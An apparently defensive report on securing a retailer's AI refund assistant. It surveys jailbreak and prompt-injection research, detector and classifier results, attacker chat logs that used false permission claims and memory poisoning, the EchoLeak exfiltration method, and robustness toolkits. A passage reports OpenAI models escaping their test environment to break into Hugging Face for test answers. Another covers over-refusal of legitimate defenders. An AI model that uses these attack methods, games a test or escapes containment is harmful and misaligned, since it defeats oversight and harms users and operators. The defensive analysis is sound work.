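Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access, in which the attacker sees everything inside the model, only its outputs with their probabilities, or only the final text. When the search program attacked a detector, it received the verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The reinforcement-learning attacker could read the methods section of the defence's paper and had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.

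The authors chose these generous terms on purpose. Following a long tradition in cryptography, they assumed that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes.

An operator also needs to know how much work an attack takes. The furniture retailer's customers see the assistant's replies but not the detector's confidence scores. If the detector can be downloaded, though, an attacker can get the scores by running a private copy. At twenty messages an hour, an attacker can make 46 attempts in less than two and a half hours. A limit of twenty messages a day would spread those attempts over three days and give staff time to notice the failures.

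The human attackers had less information. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search program attempted, while the search program succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

That comparison favours the humans because it pools everyone who tried a scenario (usually fewer than 500 people) and compares them with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the program beat the other two. These individual results are more relevant to a shop worried about one dishonest customer, but if customers share working messages on a forum, the pooled result is closer to what the shop would face.

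Very few individual human attempts worked. In one MELON scenario, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 per cent against the defended one. MELON cut the success rate by about 96 per cent, but people still broke it. In another scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent when PromptGuard was added. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have caused this rise. The competition rewarded people for resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked, so the rates depend partly on where the best players spent their time.

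### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

Anthropic tested a much narrower defence in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had language models generate harmless and harmful examples from it, then trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the request, and the other checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop it at any token, so customers don't have to wait for the complete text to be checked.

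Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The company invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the system. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

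But the prototype that human attackers tested refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no business could accept. The better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals and 23.7 per cent more computation, come from a later system that only had to recognise content about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that system with automated attacks, and it blocked over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. When they applied the improved methods to the wider set of weapons topics, the system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. So in 2025 nobody had yet shown that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and serve nearly all honest users.

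One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The service kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier had flagged a reply. An operator who tests only the classifier would miss a fault like this.

### How the successor's cascade works

Further testing found two weaknesses in the paired classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or get the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. This worked better but needed 50 per cent more computation, so they rearranged the checks into a cascade.

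1. While the protected model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score for each token.
2. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the reply continues with no further check.
4. If it crosses the threshold, the system sends the whole exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
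5. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion operations for a small separate classifier. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more accurate than either alone. The first stage can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone because it only escalates to the second stage.

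The table covers four successive versions of the system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computation, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
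| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The fall in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 system's 0.38 per cent. However, Anthropic's later version of the paired classifiers refused only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

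The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because the last rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were only as strong as the one in the first row, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The protected models, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

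No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers' failure was therefore a poor guide to what stronger attackers could do. The final system was later tested in the same kind of programme, and testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions, but that result is less reassuring given what happened with the cascade.

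### Why the two results seem to clash

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers count successes. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if one attempt works, or, for the human attackers, if any participant succeeds. Anthropic asks whether one method can answer nearly every question in detail. Under the first rule, the 2025 prototype would have failed completely, because even its most resistant question was answered at half detail in four reports. (Some of these successes were hollow. Attackers often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got a long answer that happened to score well.)

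Anthropic's stricter definition makes sense for weapons. Sharma and colleagues describe a process with many steps and assume that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A refund takes only one step, so a defence that lets an attacker succeed 60 per cent of the time would be of little use to a shop.

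People also disagree about which answers are harmful enough to count as a successful attack. After a researcher published what were said to be forbidden answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general, public information, SecurityWeek reports.

Injection detectors also have to cover a broader range of content than Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers look for a few scientific subjects that most customers never mention, so they can flag anything close to those subjects. An injection detector has to recognise any instruction that the user didn't want, and a sentence that is an attack in one email may be a real request in another.

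Feedback matters less than it might seem, because the human competitors broke the same detectors as the search program without seeing the confidence scores it used. Anthropic's testers did not see such scores either, but they did get some feedback in the 2025 programme, where they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

The number of attempts cannot explain the difference either. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system, while the search program made at most 800 per scenario. The testers could also earn more, up to $35,000 for one report, while the other competition's entire prize fund was $20,000. Most of them probably lacked automation and the expertise to use it, which the outside experts had.

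The defences also differed in strength. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked are small public classifiers. Anthropic trained a much larger model for one purpose, gave it the whole exchange to read, and retrained it when testers found new weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues did not attack Anthropic's system, so neither set of results refutes the other. A retailer that buys an off-the-shelf detector for its refund desk faces the conditions Nasr and colleagues tested, with a broad problem, a small classifier and an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

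### Attacks spread over many turns

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI to measure how much persuasion over many turns helps attackers. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports success rates of 2.2 to 64.9 per cent for single messages and 7.9 to 88.3 per cent for longer conversations.

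| Model | Single message | Many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok have similar rates in the first column, but Grok did far worse in conversation. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. That rule flags eight of the 15 models, including all three Nova variants, even though Nova 2 Lite had the lowest many-turn rate. An operator choosing a model for a chat service can compare the rates in the second column instead.

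Small differences in that column mean little. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if it divided them equally. If each conversation counts once, the gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. The tests also covered profanity and specialised advice, which a furniture shop may not care about. Cisco also has a commercial reason to conclude that customers need protection outside the model.

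Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, a setting that operators control, cut its many-turn rate from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Reasoning normally adds cost and delay, so the shop might use it only in conversations that could end in a refund. The shop should also repeat its safety tests whenever it changes such a setting.

### Making a guard block harmless requests

Some attackers may want a filter to block harmless requests. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures by amounts too small to see, so that a guard model would treat them as forbidden. In their scenario, a competitor puts such pictures on public websites, other people use them in ordinary requests, and the service blocks those requests.

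The attacker can't know what a user will write beside the picture, so Shi and colleagues tested the pictures with simulated users who asked varied questions. Between 78 and 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded across four guard models. The researchers could also steer the guard towards flagging a particular kind of content, such as violence or sexual content. This could do more damage than a refusal if the service suspends accounts flagged for such content.

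The attack needs full access to the guard's weights, so public models such as Llama Guard 3 Vision are vulnerable, while a hosted guard with private weights is probably harder to attack. Customers who photograph their own broken lamps pose little risk to the furniture retailer, but many people might copy a picture of a popular lamp from a website. If 1,000 requests a month contained an altered copy and the guard blocked 84 per cent of them, the retailer would lose $4,200 a month at $5 per blocked customer.

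The earlier cost formula treats the false positive rate as a fixed property of the filter, but an attacker who can raise that rate can increase the filter's cost without getting past it. An attacker could probably do this with text too, for example by filling a product review with phrases that trigger injection detectors. The assistant might then refuse to summarise any of the reviews. The operator can limit the damage by removing only the flagged item and processing the rest.

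### Injection results from the leading laboratories

AI laboratories publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's now include prompt-injection results for repeated attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro went as high as 92 per cent.

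If the attempts had been independent, a success rate of 4.7 per cent after one attempt would have grown to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The real curve flattens, so some targets must be much harder than others. Buyers need to see both the single-attempt and repeated-attempt rates, because they can't work out the second from the first.

The same model can also resist attacks in one job and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Extended reasoning did not make the model safe in this setting, whatever its effect on Grok in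 Cisco's test.

Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.3 per cent for similar scenarios, and attackers may find new methods, as they did against the 12 defences.

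Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But when it worked as an agent without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't necessarily make it refuse a dishonest customer, and the retailer has to worry about both.

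Comparisons across laboratories are scarcer. Wizwand's May 2026 listing, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, gives attack success rates for models without added defences: 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 27.2 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This spread suggests that an operator who rents a model can gain more protection by switching supplier than by adding a detector such as PromptGuard, although newer models have replaced at least some of those listed.

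Even Anthropic still blocks some legitimate users to protect against jailbreaks. For Opus 5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms, and it reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. It also gives some users a way around the filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. The retailer could similarly relax its refund filter for customers with a long and honest order history.

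## What attacks on deployed services show

Researchers and paid testers attack a defence to find out whether it breaks. Criminals want money or data, so they have no reason to use a clever method when a crude one works. Records of real attacks show which methods criminals choose, but only in attacks that somebody noticed.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much research assumes that attackers calculate gradients, which show which small change to an input would most increase a model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against optimised inputs. Several of the authors worked at companies such as Meta and Norton.

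Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. A security company then gave them data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks that have been around for decades.

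This sample can't rule out optimised attacks, because nobody would have sent a page for checking if an attacker had tuned it until the detector was confident that it was harmless. The authors acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

Facebook's system for stopping spam has four layers. The top ones block attacks that arrive in bulk, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models, helps mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer learns little from it. The furniture retailer could copy part of this cheaply by limiting attempts and by not telling customers which check they failed.

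In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. A count of queries, such as the 800 attempts per scenario that Nasr and colleagues allowed, is therefore a poor measure of how long an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

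The claim about gradients is narrower than it sounds, because some attacks don't use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes and keep the best ones. The search program that broke most of the 12 defences also worked without gradients, using a language model to rewrite the attacks.

The claim also depends on what outsiders can access. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call access to a network intrusion detector's gradients highly unrealistic because outsiders can't even query the detector. Anyone can query a public chatbot, so its operator can't rely on that obstacle.

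Still, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence has some value even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because they are more common than experts. This conclusion helps an operator with a small budget.

### Eight reported cases

Raff and colleagues, who use a cost model to argue against robust classifiers for most companies, also reviewed eight attacks that others had described as real or practical. They started from the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped those that lacked a detailed second source or relied only on human effort, then added some well-known research papers.

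| Case | Who was behind it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware got past Cylance's antivirus program by including text from its list of safe files | Outsiders who reported the flaw | A robust model, among other measures |
| A facial recognition service left its code and training data open to anyone | Nobody known; the service had misconfigured a server | Offline storage and less detailed answers, then a robust model |
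| Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to bill a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Emails got past Proofpoint's spam filter with the help of a copy of its model | Outsiders who reported the flaw | None, because other layers still worked |
| A copied translation model matched the original service | Academics | None, because copying every language pair would cost too much |
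| A sticker on a hat hid the wearer from face recognition | Academics | Cropping out the sticker |
| A sound made a voice check accept the wrong speaker | Academics | Accepting only registered phones |
| Bing allegedly copied Google's search results | Microsoft, which disputed the claim | None |

Most cases did not need a robust model because the attacker had an easier method, would have gained nothing useful, or would have failed against ordinary security measures. Raff and colleagues found two situations where a robust model was among the most effective remedies. In one, a leak has already given attackers the data or code they need to study the model. In the other, the company ships the model to its customers, as Cylance did, and a determined attacker can reverse-engineer it.

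The tax fraud is the only one of the eight cases in which criminals clearly made money. They took $77 million, and the main remedy would have been a better identity check. But this is only one case, and three of the others were academic demonstrations.

The selection also leaves out the attacks that a refund desk is most likely to see. Raff and colleagues excluded the 2016 attack in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts, because people carried it out by hand. That rule makes sense in a review of algorithmic attacks, but it would also exclude a customer's lie about a manager's approval.

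### What attackers typed

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a collection of prompt logs from people who had used AI models for hacking, fraud and spam. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor store these logs on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online. Most of them were jailbreaking a general-purpose assistant rather than cheating a shop's chatbot, but the logs show what they tried first and what worked.

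Talos found that users usually just claimed to have permission, often by saying that they owned the equipment, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Other users called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws). Some split a risky job across several sessions and files. One fraudster wrote into the assistant's permanent memory that every target was "pre-approved", so there was no need to repeat the claim in each conversation.

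A user who knew little about programming asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's protection. After some questions, the model built it. The model began to object as signs appeared that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then the basic tool existed.

In another log, a user wanted to send fake account updates to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user claimed that the recipients were former members of the user's website, the model accepted this and made up an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

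More skilled attackers also used ordinary language. The operators of a hacking framework called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, each with one narrow job, and wrote the agents' instructions with neutral verbs. Guardrails check each request separately, so none of the jobs looked like an attack. Talos found little or no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

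The models refused some requests. One would not run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) against a company's live website without written authorisation. But in other conversations the same user got help with password attacks after short claims such as "it's my own site". Another attacker was refused, switched to an uncensored model and got the work done there.

Defences against machine-optimised strings, such as perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, would have made no difference to these attackers, who wrote in ordinary language.

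A word filter would not have done much better. "It's my own site" contains no words worth banning, and Hephaestus avoided alarming verbs. Banning words such as "exploit" would catch some attackers, but also people doing honest security work. In one case Talos describes, the model rightly helped an apparently legitimate researcher whose instruction file listed the permitted targets, the forbidden ones and the reward for each class of flaw.

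The target owner's consent to the test distinguishes this researcher from the others, but the model can't confirm that consent from the prompt. A provider could check some claims of consent by asking the user to place a code on the target website, a common way to confirm ownership. The retailer has an easier job, because its own database can record whether a manager approved a refund. Running totals for each customer would catch a large refund claim split into small ones.

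Identity checks can fail too. Axios reports that some of the attackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts, which would pass such a check. A provider also can't stop someone from running an uncensored model at home, but that wouldn't help a person trying to cheat a shop out of a refund, because only the shop's own assistant can issue its refunds.

### Attacks that leave no record

The Talos logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use cleverer methods. Some of the exposed attackers were skilled, though, which partly answers this concern. The people behind Hephaestus could probably have used more elaborate jailbreaks if they had needed them. Talos doesn't give the total number of logs, so readers can't calculate how often a false claim of permission works. Cisco has the same commercial interest here as in its tests of closed models.

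Successful attacks can be even harder to find. A customer who gets a refund by lying may appear in the shop's records as a satisfied customer. Incident databases can also miss attacks, because a company may not notice an attack or may prefer not to report it. The scarcity of recorded prompt injections is therefore weak evidence that few occur.

The logs are also evidence only of what works against current guardrails. If providers began to check claims of permission, some attackers would give up and others would try more difficult attacks. Once an operator has blocked the easy attacks, the remaining ones will probably look more like those in adaptive tests.

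### EchoLeak and Binance

Some attacks use a company's own assistant against it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft knew of no affected customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of a weakness but not of criminal use.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email together with confidential documents. The instructions then made Copilot put confidential data into an image address, which the employee's browser would load automatically.

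Several controls failed in a row. The injection detector missed the email because its instructions seemed meant for the human recipient. A rule that removed outside links did not cover one way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

Better checks on wording might have caught this email, but a limit on Copilot's access would have worked however the attacker phrased it. Microsoft could have blocked Copilot from confidential files while it processed mail from strangers, as David C recommends, or kept images and links out of any reply that drew on such mail. Either restriction would have made Copilot less convenient for employees.

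Attackers stole about US$6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, through unauthorised withdrawals that went on for nearly four hours. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), they had access to engineers' compromised computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the wallet systems.

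A filter on the AI tool's input might not have helped, because an attacker's requests from an engineer's computer can look like the engineer's normal work. The more important failure was that someone who controlled that computer could use the tool to reach the wallets. Protecting the wallet systems with separate credentials that the tool could not use would have prevented this.

A limit on withdrawals would have reduced the damage even after the attackers got in. They took about $1.6 billion an hour, but with a cap of $100 million an hour they could have taken at most $400 million in the same time. The cap would have to run on a system that neither the engineers' computers nor the AI tool could change. When an exchange needs to move larger sums quickly, it could require two people to approve the transfer on separate devices.

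### When guardrails block the defenders

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It used a malicious dataset to run its own code on the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

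The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* states that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face's account mentions no delay. Hugging Face also runs such models as part of its business, and a company without that experience might have had to read the log by hand while the intruder was still in its systems.

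David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limits on American models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A month earlier, the same administration had blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak in its cybersecurity guardrails. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures", although its business depends on open models.

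Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder had been a group of its own models, whose hacking skills it was testing with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The break-in therefore shows what such models can do, but it isn't evidence about how criminals choose to act.

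OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which security teams can apply to join. Such a programme lets the provider consider who is asking, which a filter that reads only the log cannot do. It helps only teams that join before they need it, so Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model of their own ready before an incident.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from a contest in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent.

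In 2024, the models refused 43.8 per cent of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware. They never refused to analyse logs, a task that guardrails blocked at Hugging Face two years later. Talos writes that guardrails have become stricter as models have become better at hacking, so these rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. But a classifier that used embeddings of the whole prompts predicted refusals much better than one that used only the presence of alarming words or claims of permission, so the models were not simply matching words.

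Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't, 21.8 per cent of the time against 11.6. This seems to contradict the Talos logs, in which such claims usually worked. But the students sent single messages to older models, while many of Talos's attackers argued with newer ones over long sessions. The student figures are also less reliable than they look, because the published rates imply that only about 135 of the 2,390 prompts claimed permission. The paper's most striking result, a 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of permission and an alarming word, is based on about ten prompts.

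Campbell and colleagues also reworded prompts to remove the claim of permission, and refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. If they reworded only prompts that had been refused, as their description suggests, part of the fall may be chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The two sets of evidence are still compatible, because a model that can't verify a claim of permission can accept an attacker's false claim or reject a defender's true one.

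Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse requests, and describes a gateway that sends refused requests to a less restricted model. That can work for a company's own logged-in security staff, but in a public service it would pass the most suspicious messages to the model least likely to refuse them. The retailer can send blocked customers to staff instead. If staff record how many of those customers turn out to be honest, the retailer can also measure how often its filter wrongly blocks people in real traffic.

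## What robustness toolkits and research libraries do, and what they cost to use

A robustness toolkit is a library of attacks and defences for testing or hardening machine learning models. Much of this software is free to download, but the furniture retailer would still need someone to connect a toolkit to its refund assistant, test it and keep it up to date. Many of the defences also need access to the inside of the model, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

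### Three kinds of software

The oldest toolkits are for attacking and hardening classifiers. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library hosted by the Linux Foundation, covers evasion, poisoning, stealing models and extracting private data. CleverHans is an older collection of attacks, mainly on image classifiers, and TextAttack focuses on text models. Counterfit, a command-line tool Microsoft released in 2021, runs attacks from libraries such as ART and TextAttack, so it has much the same limits.

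Other tools test language models. NVIDIA's garak sends a model many known attack prompts and scores the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT can also have a second language model write the attacks and adjust them during a conversation. Both need only a way to send messages and read replies, so they work on hosted models. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer and colleagues, 2025) presents a research toolbox of the same name, which needs the model's weights.

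Guardrail frameworks, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Protect AI's LLM Guard and Meta's LlamaFirewall, run checks on each request or reply passing between the customer and the model. They save the operator from writing the connecting code, but most of the protection comes from the detectors they run. LLM Guard checks for injections with Protect AI's detector, which Nasr and colleagues broke, and LlamaFirewall includes Prompt Guard 2, which missed many of Albrethsen and colleagues' jailbreaks. A framework can't make either detector more accurate. When the detector is a general-purpose language model, however, a well-worded check can help, as Koutidis and colleagues found with NeMo Guardrails.

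### What ART's defences need

The main way the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) hardens a model is adversarial training. Its *art.defences.trainer* page describes a trainer that replaces half of each batch of labelled examples with attacked versions and trains the classifier on the mixture. By default, it goes through the whole training set 20 times. It needs access to the classifier's gradients and the ability to change its weights.

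A more demanding version has default settings for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It goes through the data 205 times and takes seven gradient steps to build each attack, so every update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The attack can change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit that has no obvious equivalent for words. ART's developers warn that users must evaluate adversarial training carefully, case by case.

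Defensive distillation trains a second classifier on the first classifier's output probabilities, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.evasion* page. The operator needs a trained classifier, a dataset and a second model to train.

ART also has detectors that try to recognise attacked inputs. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.evasion* page, two use the classifier's activations, the internal numbers that Anthropic's probe also uses. A third is a separate classifier that the operator trains on clean and attacked examples. It doesn't need the main model, so a retailer with a hosted model could use it. But the retailer would still have to collect and label the examples, which is most of the work of training any filter.

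Most of the defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) that change the input are for pictures, sound or video. One is JPEG compression, which may remove small changes to pixels. The retailer could compress customers' photographs of broken lamps before sending them to a hosted model, but it couldn't also train the model on compressed pictures, which ART does by default. The documentation refers readers to research on the weaknesses of this defence.

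Changing the output is less useful for a chat service. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.postprocessor* page lists ways to round a classifier's scores, add noise to them or hide the low ones, so that an attacker learns less from them, but an assistant's reply contains no such scores. If the retailer's own filter produces scores, the retailer can keep them private without a library.

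Randomised smoothing, the method that inspired SmoothLLM, adds random noise to several copies of an input and combines the classifier's answers. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) uses 32 copies by default, according to its *art.estimators.certification.randomized_smoothing* page. The method can certify that the answer won't change if an attacker alters the numbers in the input by less than a certain amount. ART's version requires access to the model itself, and this kind of noise can't be added to a typed sentence.

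Attacking a model takes less access than defending it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can work with a classifier that it can only query, as long as it has a function that returns predictions, the shape of the input and the number of classes. In its *ART BlackBox Classifier* demonstration, the developers host a classifier on an IBM cloud service and attack it using only its predictions. The retailer could attack a hosted picture filter in the same way, since the filter has two classes, allowed and blocked. The assistant doesn't fit this format because it can write any reply and has no fixed set of classes.

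### What TextAttack needs

An attack in TextAttack has four parts. The goal defines success, such as getting a blocked message past a refund filter. A transformation generates changes, such as synonym swaps, constraints reject any that alter the meaning too much, and a search method determines what to try next. TextFooler, one of the built-in attacks, ranks the words by how much they affect the filter's score and replaces the most important first.

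Most of these attacks need only a model that accepts text and returns scores, so the retailer could use them on its own filter. Ranking the words in a 60-word message takes about 60 queries. If a full attack took 300 queries, attacking 1,000 messages would cost about $45 at AWS's price for hosted filtering. Paying staff to read the results would cost far more.

Someone has to read the attacks that a toolkit reports as successful, because many are not valid. TextAttack's developers examined two leading synonym attacks and found that 38 per cent of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to preserve meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A garbled message that gets past the filter does harm only if the assistant also acts on it.

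TextAttack defends a model by finding attacks against it and retraining it on them, so the operator must be able to train the model. The default settings in TextAttack's *Training API Reference* are three passes through the data, the first without attacks.

TextAttack can also rewrite a file of examples without using the operator's model, to produce more training or test data. The results need checking, since the developers' demonstration turned "a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" into "a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema". The tool can also reword prompts and send them to a hosted language model, which would let the retailer check whether the assistant still refuses a false refund claim when the wording changes.

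| Defence | What it needs | Can the retailer use it with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ART) | Weights, gradients, labelled data, retraining | No |
| Defensive distillation (ART) | A trained classifier, a dataset, a second model to train | No |
| Activation detector (ART) | The model's internal activations | No |
| Separate input detector (ART) | Clean and attacked examples, training | Yes |
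| Picture compression (ART) | The picture | Yes, but without retraining the model |
| Rounding or noise on scores (ART) | Numeric class scores | Not for chat replies |
| Randomised smoothing (ART) | The model, numeric inputs, 32 runs by default | Not for text |
| Adversarial training (TextAttack) | A model the operator can train, labelled text | No |
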